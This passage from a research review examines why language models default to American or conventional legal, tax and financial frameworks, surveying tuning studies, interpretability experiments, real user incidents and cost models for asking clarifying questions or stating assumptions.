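Mor-Lan and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly by comparing about a dozen open-weight base models, from families such as Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, with their tuned versions. Base models tend to continue a prompt instead of answering it, so each prompt began with three solved examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as "What is 2+2?"

In every family, the tuned models had higher US-bias scores than the base models. Regional bias, which is favouring some countries over others that share the same language, tended to be lower in the tuned models. Larger models also had higher US-bias scores, even among the base models, which suggests that part of the default exists before tuning.

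However, a base model may not be entirely free of tuning. Another study, on geopolitical bias, found that the base version of GLM 4 behaved unlike the other base models, possibly because it had already been trained on instruction-style data. Mor-Lan and colleagues also used a GLM-4 model. If some of their base models had been trained on such data, their comparison would understate the effect of tuning.

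They attribute both changes to the number of answers that models give. If someone asks in German for the minimum age for a driving licence, a base model might give one age, while a tuned model might list the ages in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the United States. The list treats the German-speaking countries more evenly, but it also includes the American answer.

Across the pairs of models, US bias tended to increase more where tuning added more answers (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation between the number of added answers and the fall in regional bias was only 0.47 and was not statistically significant.

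The 0.95 is probably inflated because the two quantities overlap. The count includes any distinct answer that is valid in some locale. If that includes the American answer, adding it to a response raises both the count and the US-bias score. A fairer test would count only the non-American answers and check whether models that list more of them also mention the US more often.

### Is a longer answer worse?

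Whether this change harms users depends on what the extra answers replace. One question in the test asks for the days of the weekend. In Israel, they are Friday and Saturday. Here are two possible replies to the Hebrew version:

- "Saturday and Sunday."
- "Friday and Saturday in Israel, and Saturday and Sunday in the United States."

Both replies count equally towards US bias, but only the first misleads an Israeli. The second is thorough, though longer than necessary. The first may not be specifically American, since most of the world has the same weekend as the United States, and the score doesn't correct for this.

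If tuning mainly turned replies like the first into replies like the second, it would help users without changing the score. If it added American answers to replies that were already correct, it would raise the score, and users would lose little more than the time spent reading the additions. It would do real harm if it removed the local answer or listed several answers without saying where each applies.

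Mor-Lan and colleagues say that tuning makes models less likely to erase local answers, which suggests that models add extra examples to be thorough. But they also argue that usually choosing the US as the extra example is itself a bias. This seems right, since a Korean speaker who needs a second example has no reason to prefer an American one to a Japanese one. To measure the harm, researchers could compare how often the correct local answer is missing, or lacks a country label, before and after tuning.

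### Do American raters cause the default?

Concern about tuning began with studies of the opinions models express. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. Before tuning, Llama 2's survey answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', but afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Tuning also moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia.

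Tuning also affected how well models guessed the secret word after reading conversations from a word-guessing game. Tuning one Mistral model raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers, which widened the gap between the groups.

These models are now obsolete, and the study didn't test whether American raters were responsible. Only one of the four chat models learned from human preferences. The other three learned from preferences generated by GPT-4, so the process didn't require human raters, although GPT-4 might pass on an American bias indirectly.

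Starling, one of those three, also provides evidence against a simple link between preferences and defaults. During tuning, a second model, called a reward model, scored Starling's answers. The reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 with Americans' ranking in a 2023 opinion poll, but Starling's own ranking stayed close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that tuning may leave preferences unchanged on subjects that the tuning questions don't cover. Tax and inheritance could be such subjects if they are rare in tuning data.

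Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that tuning had a larger effect. They gave seven pairs of base and tuned models 79 invented disputes between countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Most base models were close to neutral. After tuning, Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, and six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

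The title overstates this result. The experiment compared models before and after tuning but did not examine the people involved. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

Favouring a country in a dispute is also different from assuming its laws. In Wang and Suresh's audit, newer Qwen models almost never applied Chinese rules to English prompts. If tuning gave those models a similar preference for China, that preference did not determine which country's law they used.

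Tuning can push models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), tuning made Llama more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norms more closely. Developers tune models on different material, so the effects are likely to differ.

None of these studies varied where the raters lived. A direct test would be to tune separate copies of the same base model with the same questions, using raters from a different country for each copy, and then ask each copy about law and money without naming a country.

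### Sharing knowledge across languages

When a model learns a fact in English, developers usually want it to know that fact in every language. This is useful for "What percentage of the body is water?" but not for "What is the emergency number?", which depends on the country. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested whether making a model share more knowledge across languages weakens its local answers.

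The researchers started with a base version of Gemma 3 12B and trained it in three ways. The simplest used 6,000 English instructions and answers translated into six languages. The second also made the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation more alike. The third taught the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, so that it could transfer its English abilities to other languages. A fourth method involved no further training and instead shifted the model's internal activations towards English while it ran.

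All four methods raised average general-knowledge scores in the six languages by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but they all reduced accuracy on everyday-life questions that didn't name the country, by up to 3.4 points on average. As training progressed, the models also chose American or British answers more often when the question was in another language.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models because the researchers controlled the training. None of the methods used people's preferences between answers, so American answers can become more common without American raters. Translated English examples are a plausible cause, because translation leaves their assumptions in place. To test this, researchers could compare the effects of training on translated examples and on examples that people wrote in each language.

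The losses are small, and some may not reflect errors. The test accepted answers from only one country per language, so a Spanish answer that was right in Mexico but not in Spain counted as wrong. The test also covered everyday culture, not law.

The model still held some of the knowledge it had stopped using. Han and colleagues compared its activations on questions with and without a named country, then added the average difference back while it answered. This raised the accuracy of the model trained on translated instructions from 46.9% to 48.1%. Such corrections had less effect on models with stronger cross-language training, so those models may have lost some local knowledge.

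*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found a larger amount of unused knowledge in released models. Most questions offered a local answer and an American one. On questions about cities, Gemma-2-9B chose the local answer 43% of the time when the language was the only clue to the country, and every time when the prompt included where the user lived. On questions about names, the share rose from 61% to 91%.

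The gap between the two kinds of prompt was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 points in Gemma-2-9B to 22 in Gemma-2-27B, and from 37 in Llama-3.1-8B to 20 in Llama-3.1-70B. More capable models therefore seem better at using the information they have stored, but they don't do so reliably.

Two-option questions may overstate this knowledge. A model told that the user lives in Turkey only needs to recognize which of two cities sounds Turkish. The same problem affected the finance test, where models could pick an Islamic-sounding answer without knowing the rule. On questions drawn from an existing cultural test, naming the country raised Gemma-2-9B's share of local answers only from 75% to 86%.

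### Where a cue changes the answer

Elbadry and colleagues looked inside eight open-weight models to find where a cue such as "I am a Muslim" takes effect. A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see what changes.

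The researchers chose questions on which the cue had changed a correct conventional answer into an incorrect Islamic one, and then did the following:

1. Run the question without the cue and save the activations.
2. Run it again with the cue, but at one layer replace the activations at the end of the prompt with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the model returns to the conventional answer.
4. Repeat for every other layer.

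They did this with five kinds of cue: the Shariah request, a religion, an occupation, a location and a name. In the early layers, the replacement made no difference, because later layers could still pick up the cue from the rest of the prompt. From a certain depth onwards, it restored the conventional answer in 59% to 100% of cases. This table shows that depth as a percentage of the way through the network, next to each model's error rate among Islamic answers after the Shariah request:

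| Model | Depth at which the answer reverts | Islamic Fake Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic) | 84% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 69% |
| SILMA-9B (Arabic) | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 75% |

The researchers changed the activations and observed the effect, so this is causal evidence that the cue's influence on the answer becomes fixed in the second half of the network. The exact depths are less certain. Elbadry and colleagues report that the depth for a single cue varied by up to 42 percentage points between models, which is impossible if every result lies between 55% and 84%.

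The other study that used Gemma-2-9B found a similar depth. When researchers copied activations from a prompt in another language, or from one that named a country, the local answer became most likely between layers 23 and 30. That is 55% to 71% of the way through the model's 42 layers, a range that includes the finance result of 67%.

The agreement may have little to do with institutions. Both tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model has to select an option at some point whatever the subject. Replacing the activations after that point will bring back the earlier choice. Running the same procedure on questions about arithmetic or geography would show whether choosing a framework differs from choosing any other answer.

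Elbadry and colleagues also found that models with a later turning point made fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.78. They suggest that a later decision leaves more time for knowledge to influence the answer. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly −1, and several belong to the same families. They did not test whether moving the turning point changes accuracy.

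### Reading the layers in between

Patching shows where the cue takes effect, but not why the model then picks the wrong Islamic answer instead of the right one. To investigate this, Elbadry and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the four options, as if the model had to answer at that point. Unlike patching, it doesn't change the activations.

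In six of the eight models, the correct Islamic answer led the incorrect one in the early layers and then fell behind. In ALLaM, it led by 59 percentage points at its peak and finished 31 points behind. The correct answer never led in the two Gemma-3 models. The researchers conclude that the six models had the correct answer but suppressed it, while the Gemma-3 models lacked it.

This conclusion is stronger than the readings support. The analysis included only questions that the model eventually got wrong, so the incorrect answer had to overtake any answer that led early on. The early probabilities may also be misleading, because activations in those layers are not yet in the form that the model uses to produce an answer. These probabilities might partly reflect a preference for an option's letter, which strongly affected some of these models.

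ALLaM's other results also suggest that it lacks some of the knowledge. It had the largest early lead but scored only 4.9 out of 10 when it wrote its own answers about the AAOIFI standards in *SAHM*. To test for suppression, researchers could disable the parts of the network that reverse the lead and see whether the correct answer returns. If it returned on most questions, improving how the model uses its knowledge would matter more than adding new facts.

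Elbadry and colleagues also found that Islamic cues turned a correct conventional answer into an incorrect Islamic one 1,084 times, while conventional cues did the reverse only 122 times. They treat this as a sign that the models' Islamic knowledge is weaker. But these models rarely chose Islamic answers without a cue, so conventional cues had few correct Islamic answers to change. Dividing each count by the number of answers that could have changed would give a fairer comparison.

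### Which causes have experimental support?

Tuning is the best-supported cause of US-centred answers. These answers became more common after tuning in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, and Han and colleagues produced a similar change in a model they trained themselves. The influence of American raters is plausible but untested.

Training text almost certainly matters, since a model can't apply rules it has never encountered. But *MAPLE*, the only direct experiment here, examines labels on the text rather than the amount of American material. Researchers could test the effect of the amount by training otherwise identical models on different proportions of American text and asking them questions that don't name a country.

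The idea that models choose the framework they know best also remains untested, and hidden instructions are not necessary for a default.

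## Reports from people who use chatbots

A test can show that a model applied the wrong country's rules, but the harm depends on what the user does next. Few published accounts report what a real user did. In the clearest one, from Canada, an accountant caught the mistake in time.

### An American tax plan in Ontario

A business owner brought a tax-planning idea to Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, fairly confident that it would work. When Lewis asked where it came from, the client showed him a prompt and an AI tool's response. The client hadn't realised that the response described American tax rules, and the plan would not have applied to a Canadian resident. Lewis tells the story in CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, one of two reports that Wang and Suresh cite as examples of the problem.

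Lewis saw the conversation, so this is better evidence than a client's recollection. But the account leaves out which AI tool and tax technique were involved and whether the prompt mentioned Canada. It also comes from Dext, a bookkeeping software company that promoted its own AI product in the same article.

Other Canadian professionals describe similar errors. An expert quoted in Cottage Life's *Financial experts are asking people to stop using AI for tax advice* says AI often draws on outdated or American tax law and misses differences between British Columbia and Ontario. *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop* (Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey by Dext of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers. Only 7% had never come across a mistake from a public AI tool. Among the rest, 44% spent up to three hours a month correcting such mistakes, and 38% spent four to ten hours.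 Most errors involved matters such as business expenses and payroll, and the reported figures don't show how many came from foreign rules.

CanadianSME also misreports the survey's most alarming figure, writing that half of businesses had lost money because of incorrect AI advice. According to Fintech.ca (2026), half of the respondents *knew of* businesses that had. For example, if the 500 respondents each had 100 clients, and half of the respondents knew of one client that had lost money, that would be 250 businesses out of 50,000, or 0.5%.

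### Foreign law in court papers

Courts keep better records because litigants have to put their arguments in writing. In the Irish High Court case *Reddan -v- An Bord Pleanála* (Nolan, 2025), a man without a lawyer challenged planning permission for a golf club and described an architect's statement as "subordination to perjury". According to *AI in Litigation*, by the law firm William Fry, the judge said that the phrase doesn't exist in Irish law, probably came from Scottish or American law, and had "all the hallmarks" of ChatGPT or a similar tool.

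The litigant said that he had found the principle through online legal research, so a chatbot's involvement is likely but unproven. The principle's foreign origin is also uncertain, because the phrase looks like a garbled version of "subornation of perjury", a term that several common-law countries use for inducing someone to lie under oath. The court refused him permission to proceed because his allegations did not amount to substantial grounds, not because he had cited the principle.

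The other court cases that William Fry describes mostly involve invented citations. In one, a claimant against a London council relied on five cases that did not exist. Inventing a case is a different error from citing a real American case in an English court, so a count of court cases involving AI errors doesn't show how often chatbots supply foreign law.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots often rely heavily on American and historic law. Its list of signs that someone has used AI includes unfamiliar citations (sometimes from the US), American spelling and references to overseas cases. The guidance gives no examples or counts. English courts do sometimes consider overseas decisions, so a foreign citation is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a mistake.

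### Employment claims in Britain and Austria

The other report Wang and Suresh cite is a guide by Yerty that warns people against using ChatGPT in British employment disputes. By their account, the guide says general chatbots apply law from the wrong country and miss tribunal deadlines. Better sources confirm that AI is causing problems in employment tribunals, but they don't establish that foreign law is the reason.

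*Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 42BR, reports that claims for interim relief rose from about 20 a year nationally to about 20 a month in each regional office. Interim relief is a British remedy that can keep an employee's pay going until the hearing after certain kinds of dismissal, such as dismissal for whistleblowing. A hopeless claim for it therefore suggests that the claimant found the right country's law but misapplied it.

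Furney reports in *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* that some AI-written submissions cite case law that does not apply. These could be American cases or irrelevant British ones.

An employee could lose a valid claim by relying on another country's law. The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026) covers a warning from AK Niederösterreich, the chamber that represents employees in Lower Austria, about AI advice. In Germany, employees normally have three weeks after receiving written notice to challenge a dismissal, but in Austria they usually have two. An employee in Austria who received the letter on 1 June and relied on the German deadline might file on 20 June, five days too late.

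People in both countries write in German, so a model could not infer the correct deadline from the language of the question. If the answer were only "you have three weeks", nothing in it would alert the employee either. But the example is a warning about what could happen and does not document an actual lost claim.

### Ordinary questions, asked by researchers

Some organisations have tested chatbots with the questions their clients or readers ask. In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard six questions typical of the Open University's free law clinic. The first answers often relied on American law without saying so. For most of the questions, the researchers got an answer based on English law only after asking whether any English law covered the problem.

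These models are long obsolete, but the follow-up question is still informative because only someone who already suspected a mistake would ask it. The answer would also mislead a tenant in Cardiff, since Wales has its own law on renting.

Shepherd complained in *ChatGPT for contract drafting*, an article for Solicitors Journal, that ChatGPT "never asks you what the governing law should be". The article describes one lawyer's experience and seems to date from soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models.

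The British consumer organisation Which? tested five much newer AI tools, putting 15 personal finance questions to the free version of each. Its investigation is undated but mentions GPT-5.5. The answers tended to centre on the US unless the question mentioned the UK. Asked about travel insurance for people with medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who had treatment a year ago might think they didn't need to mention it, and the insurer could later refuse their claim.

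All five tools asked for the user's salary before estimating how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, so they could detect some missing details. The researchers presumably connected from Britain. If so, Gemini's answer also suggests that a British connection does not always prevent American answers, even though network location determined which country Gemini assumed in Chen and Koudas's experiment.

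Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search on gave different results. Both objections are reasons not to treat the investigation as a measure of how often users get American answers.

### Do users notice?

Researchers asked these questions, and they already knew which country's rules should apply. No published study seems to have examined whether immigrants, Muslim bank customers or people outside the United States notice a wrong framework, correct it or act on it. Wang and Suresh didn't measure this and say it needs studies with users.

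Surveys show that many people trust chatbots in general. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, from Which?, reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults, 51% of whom used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. The survey also found that 17% relied on AI for financial advice and 12% always or often relied on it for legal advice. But someone who generally trusts a chatbot might still distrust an answer that mentions the IRS.

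An experiment could directly measure how such answers affect what people plan to do. Researchers could recruit Chinese-speaking employees in Germany and show each of them an answer about unemployment insurance. They would randomly vary whether the answer followed German or Chinese rules and whether it named the country. Participants would say what they planned to do next, and the researchers would then tell them the correct rule. A similar experiment with customers of Islamic banks could use answers about Islamic and conventional contracts.

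### From a wrong answer to a loss

For a user to lose something, several things have to go wrong in turn. The share of users harmed is the product of four shares:

- the share of answers that rely on the wrong framework
- the share of those errors that users miss
- the share of missed errors that users act on
- the share of those actions that lead to a loss

Suppose 10% of answers rely on the wrong framework, users miss 60% of these errors and act on half of those, and a quarter of these actions cause a loss. Then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.75% of users lose something. These figures are invented. Audits like Wang and Suresh's help estimate the first but not the other three.

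The two cases in which a real person appears to have received foreign rules cover different parts of this path:

| Step | Canadian business owner | Irish litigant |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot used another country's rules | Yes | Suspected by the judge |
| The user missed the error | Yes | Apparently |
| The user acted on the answer | Only by taking it to an accountant | Yes, in court papers |
| The user lost something because of it | None reported | Not shown |

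Neither case documents every step from a wrong framework to a loss, though such losses may well have happened.

Some mistakes are more likely than others to be noticed in time. A traveller who has read about a 180-day limit may be corrected by an insurer's application form that asks about the past two years. A person who contacts the wrong agency will probably lose time, but the agency may tell them where to go. But a deadline can pass without anyone pointing it out.

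A chatbot answer that covers only conventional loans could harm a Muslim customer who wants to avoid interest, even if the customer loses no money. They might sign a contract that they believe their religion forbids, and a conventional bank would have no reason to stop them. This is plausible given how most models answered English finance questions, but there seems to be no documented case.

Case reports also can't supply the missing shares, because they show that a failure occurs but not how often. Lewis's client is on record only because an accountant asked where the idea came from. People who received correct answers had no reason to report them, which makes failures look more common than they are, but people who never learned they had missed a benefit couldn't report it, which has the opposite effect.

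### Who has to check the answer

Wang and Suresh argue that users typically have to catch a wrong framework themselves, and that multilingual users who know little about local institutions are especially vulnerable. They infer this from how models behave and haven't observed it in users.

Some evidence supports the argument. The guidance for judges in England and Wales says that litigants without lawyers rarely have the skills to check a chatbot's legal information and may have no other source of help. Elizabeth Mulholland, who runs the charity Prosper Canada, told Balakrishnan that people with modest incomes struggle to find reliable tax advice. They are less likely to have an accountant who would notice that a chatbot's tax plan was based on American rules. Ryan and Hardie also found that the paid version of ChatGPT did better overall than the free tools, so people with less money may have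 received worse answers as well as less help in checking them.

Court statistics seem to support this, but they are harder to interpret. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *CFLP GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) draws on 520 cases in which court records note suspected or confirmed use of generative AI. People representing themselves account for more than 78% of the Australian cases. They may make more mistakes than lawyers, use chatbots more often, or be less able to hide that use. The figure also covers every kind of AI use, not just uses involving foreign law.

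Newcomers may not always be the most exposed. People who have just moved to a country know that its rules are unfamiliar, so they may name the country in their question or check the answer more carefully. Long-standing residents may see no need to do either. Lewis's client ran a business and had access to an accountant, but didn't recognise American tax rules.

The harm also depends on what people would do without a chatbot. Ryan and Hardie cite a 2023 survey in which 52% of people with a legal problem had professional help, 11% had help from others such as friends or family, and 37% had none. An employee who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake is no worse off than if they had never learned that they could bring a claim. But a tenant in England who withholds rent over a broken boiler, as some American states allow, could face eviction and be worse off than if they had done nothing.

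## Ways to reduce the problem

Suppose a borrower asks what happens if they pay late, without naming a country or type of contract. The model can ask for the missing details, state its assumptions, compare several answers, or infer the details from the user's location or past conversations. These methods help it find the right framework, while better sources and training mainly help it describe that framework's rules accurately.

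### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a share p of users live under the framework that the model assumes. A wrong framework costs a user L on average, and answering a question costs c. If the model assumes, the average cost is (1 − p) × L, because only the users outside the default lose anything. If it asks, everyone pays c. Asking is therefore better when:

(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong framework wastes an hour of the user's time and a question takes 15 seconds to answer, c ÷ L is 15 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.4%. Asking is then better unless the default fits more than about 99.6% of users. If a mistake wastes only a minute, the threshold falls to 75%, so a model can reasonably guess which days make up the weekend.

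The average loss from a wrong answer may be less than an hour, because some people notice the mistake or never act on the answer. If only 7.5% of wrong answers wasted an hour, the average loss would be 4.5 minutes and the threshold would be about 94%.

The formula also assumes that the model answers correctly once it is told the framework. When asked for a Shariah-compliant option, Gemma-3-27B gave a correct Islamic rule in only 41% of its answers. If asking prevented the loss only 41% of the time, the threshold would still be about 99%. So even a model with patchy knowledge should usually ask, as long as its mistakes in the right framework are no more harmful than an answer from the wrong one.

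### Who bears the loss

An average doesn't show how the lost time is distributed among users. Suppose 997 of 1,000 users live under the default institution. If the model assumes the default, the other three lose an hour each, or 180 minutes in total. If it asks, every user loses 15 seconds, or 250 minutes in total. The formula therefore favors assuming, even though the whole loss then falls on three people.

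Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm that the hour represents. Three people who each waste an hour on the wrong agency's website are inconvenienced. But if one of them misses the deadline to challenge a dismissal, the seconds saved by many other users don't obviously make up for it. A company that tracks only average satisfaction would probably not notice this harm, because 997 of the 1,000 users got a faster answer.

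Wrong defaults may also harm the same few people repeatedly. Someone who has moved abroad could get answers that assume the wrong country when asking about tax, then rent, then parental leave. A separate calculation for each question would miss this repeated harm.

### Asking a good question

A model often needs to ask more than one question, because the answer about late payment may depend on the country, the contract and the date. The formula applies to each missing detail separately, and the model should first ask about the one most likely to change the answer.

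Models tend to find too many things to ask. In the 2024 experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, three models generated follow-up questions for vague queries and kept only those that all three considered important. That still left an average of 9.3 questions per query, which would take about 140 seconds to answer at 15 seconds each. A group of 251 people checked a sample of the questions and judged about 76% of them important.

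The questions came with lists of possible answers, and people judged only about 75% of those lists complete. In a question about institutions, an incomplete list may offer only the dominant ones, which repeats the original problem. A user in Nairobi who has to choose between "US, UK or Canada" still can't get the right answer. An open question such as "Which country's rules apply to you?" avoids this, although some users won't know the answer.

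Training could make models ask clarifying questions more often, but the reward has to cover the whole exchange. If graders see only the first reply, a question looks like a failure to answer. If they reward every question, the model will learn to ask even when the user has already named the country. A fair test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether they include the missing detail. A model that asks in 80% of the incomplete cases should ask in far fewer of the complete ones, perhaps 5%. Asking in 80% of both would irritate users without showing that the model can tell when the detail is missing. The test should also check whether the model uses the user's reply in its next answer.

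### Stating the scope first

A model can also answer immediately and begin by stating its assumption, such as "Assuming you have a conventional loan in the United States". Wang and Suresh recommend this whenever a model follows one country's rules before it knows where the user is. Users who fit the assumption only have to read a few extra words, but the others have to notice those words and write back.

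Let s be the time it takes to read the statement, r the time it takes to correct it, and m the share of users outside the default who overlook it. The average cost is:

s + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × r + m × L]

The table uses invented values: reading the statement takes 2 seconds, correcting it takes 30 seconds, and 10% of the affected users overlook it. As before, a wrong framework wastes an hour and a question takes 15 seconds. All figures in the table are in seconds.

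| | Assume silently | State the scope | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if the default fits 60% of users | 1,440 | 157 | 15 |
| Average if it fits 90% | 360 | 41 | 15 |
| Average if it fits 99% | 36 | 6 | 15 |
| Average if it fits 99.9% | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Each user inside the default | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Each user outside the default | 3,600 | 389 | 15 |

With these values, when the default fits more than about 97% of users, stating the scope is better on average than asking. If nobody overlooked the statement, that threshold would fall to about 57%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many people notice a scope statement, which Wang and Suresh want researchers to test with users. For people outside the default, asking is by far the best option in every row.

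OpenAI (2025) gives examples of when a model should state an assumption and when it should avoid making one in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction. OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" But when someone asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean or cover the possibilities, unless it already knows which team the user supports.

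The Rochester example suits questions where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but it would be a poor model for a question about dismissal. The rejected question also offers only two American cities, although there is a Rochester in England. The approved answer handles this better because "a different Rochester" could be in any country.

### Comparing several frameworks

If a model has to answer before it knows the location, Wang and Suresh prefer that it briefly compare jurisdictions rather than answer for just one without saying so. They warn that a long comparison is hard to read.

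A comparison works best when there are few possibilities and users can recognise which one applies to them. For example, a model could say, "If your contract charges interest, the debt will keep growing. If it is a murabaha, the price is fixed, but you may owe a donation to charity." These two sentences cover the main possibilities. They also help someone who is still deciding between the two contracts and couldn't answer if the model asked which one they had.

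Listing the possible answers doesn't work for the minimum wage, which differs between countries and sometimes between cities. A model can't list them all, and a short list needs a rule for which places to include. Tuned models already tend to add the American answer to lists where nobody asked for it. In most such cases, users would spend less time answering a 15-second question about where they live than reading about five countries where they don't.

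### Language and identity as clues

Instead of asking where a user lives, a model could guess from the language of the question. Wang and Suresh argue against this, because immigrants, international students and people with a family language often write in the language they find most comfortable. That language shows what they can read, but it may have little to do with whose laws they live under.

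A guess that is usually right can still waste more time than asking users where they live. Suppose 95% of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, a wrong answer wastes an hour, and answering a clarifying question takes 15 seconds. Assuming that Chinese law applies would then waste an average of three minutes per user, twelve times as long as the question takes.

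A user's religion is a poor guide to whether they want Islamic or conventional finance, since most banking assets are conventional even in Bahrain and Pakistan. Inferring the religion from a name adds another guess. Religion does determine which law applies in some cases, such as inheritance in India, but a model can ask for the user's religion when such a question comes up.

A model can often ask a less personal question. When a payment is late, "Does your contract charge interest?" gives the model better information than "Are you Muslim?", and the borrower doesn't have to discuss their faith.

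### Location and saved details

Software can supply a user's location automatically. In Chen and Koudas's experiment, ChatGPT used the location that an application declared, while Gemini used the location of the network. Either location could have corrected an American default for someone in Dublin.

A person's location doesn't always determine which rules apply. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American in Dublin may need both countries' rules. Someone in Toronto may be asking about their mother's pension in Portugal. It is therefore better for a model that relies on location to state its assumption ("Assuming you mean Ireland").

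Some assistants also remember earlier conversations. *LUCid* tests whether models can find and use a relevant fact from an earlier conversation on a different topic. For example, a user asks for a reliable mobile carrier, and only an unrelated earlier conversation reveals that they live in Britain. Its 1,936 questions cover location, religion, age, health, profession and preferred style.

Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B) answered with different amounts of information about the user. Qwen, one of the four, also judged whether each answer suited that user, and its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 100 (a kappa of 0.83). These are the average percentages of suitable answers:

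| What the model received | Location questions | Religion questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 10 | 25 | 46 |
| The question and 50 past conversations | Not reported | Not reported | 52 |
| The question and only the relevant conversations | 83 | 55 | 76 |
| The question and the fact itself | 99.7 | 99.7 | 95 |

Giving the models fifty of a user's past conversations raised the share of suitable answers by only about 6 points overall. Gemini gained 15 points, while the other three models gained between 2 and 4. Stating the relevant fact about the user directly raised the share by about 50 points. The models could therefore adapt to a user when told this fact, but they rarely inferred it from the user's history.

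Unrelated conversations caused much of the drop in suitable answers. Qwen gave suitable answers 74% of the time when it saw only the relevant conversations, 60% when the history contained five conversations, 54% with ten and 47.5% with 200. With no history, it gave suitable answers 46% of the time.

Assistants with long conversation histories usually search those histories and give the model only what looks relevant. This worked even less well in *LUCid*. On the 895 questions about location, religion and age, a standard search placed a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time, and the best of the five systems reached 3%. These systems look for text on a similar subject, so they can miss a conversation about British school holidays when the question is about mobile carriers.

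The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing the relevant conversations that least resembled the question and surrounding them with other conversations that most resembled it. Real histories would often contain easier clues, such as an earlier question about British tax, so the figures show a weakness in the method more than how often it usually fails.

They also tried telling models to look for facts that would change the answer, even if the subject seemed unrelated. On the hard questions, this raised how often Qwen put the relevant conversation in its top ten out of thirty from 13% to 35%. Picking ten conversations at random would succeed about a third of the time, so the instruction mostly stopped Qwen from doing worse than chance.

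*LUCid* measures whether an answer suits the user's country or religion, and few of its questions resemble requests for legal advice. Its 99.7% result for location therefore shows that models nearly always answer for the right country once they know it, but not that they would get that country's tenancy law right.

### The privacy cost

Using personal details raises privacy concerns even when it improves the answer. A saved history may reveal a user's religion, health or immigration status to anyone who gains access to the account. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religious beliefs and health. People may also dislike finding that an assistant has inferred their religion, especially if the inference is wrong.

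The results from *LUCid* suggest that better answers don't require users to reveal so much. Qwen did far better with one stated fact (95%) than with 200 conversations (47.5%), which took an average of about 36,500 tokens (words and word fragments). A short profile that the user can see and edit could therefore be more useful and less intrusive than a large archive.

For most legal questions, a saved user profile would need only a country and perhaps a state or province. It should be easy to override. Someone who moved from Britain to Canada may have an outdated profile, and a statement such as "Using the UK, from your saved settings" would let them notice the mistake.

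### Telling the model which culture to adopt

Developers can also describe the user's culture in the system prompt. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this "cultural prompting" on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1. The models answered a 24-question survey about work and values 50 times, first without a stated culture and then with prompts for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

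The survey produces scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Luther and Brown compared each model's scores with a country's published scores and added up the six differences. A total of 90 would mean an average gap of 15 points per dimension.

When the prompt named no culture, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance from the six target countries for every model except Llama 3.1, which moved further from the target for five of the six countries.

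DeepSeek-V3.1's distance fell from 1,037 to 792. Luther and Brown call this a decrease of 30.87%, but it is about 24%. They seem to have divided the change by the final figure instead of the original one, so their percentages for the other models may also be too high.

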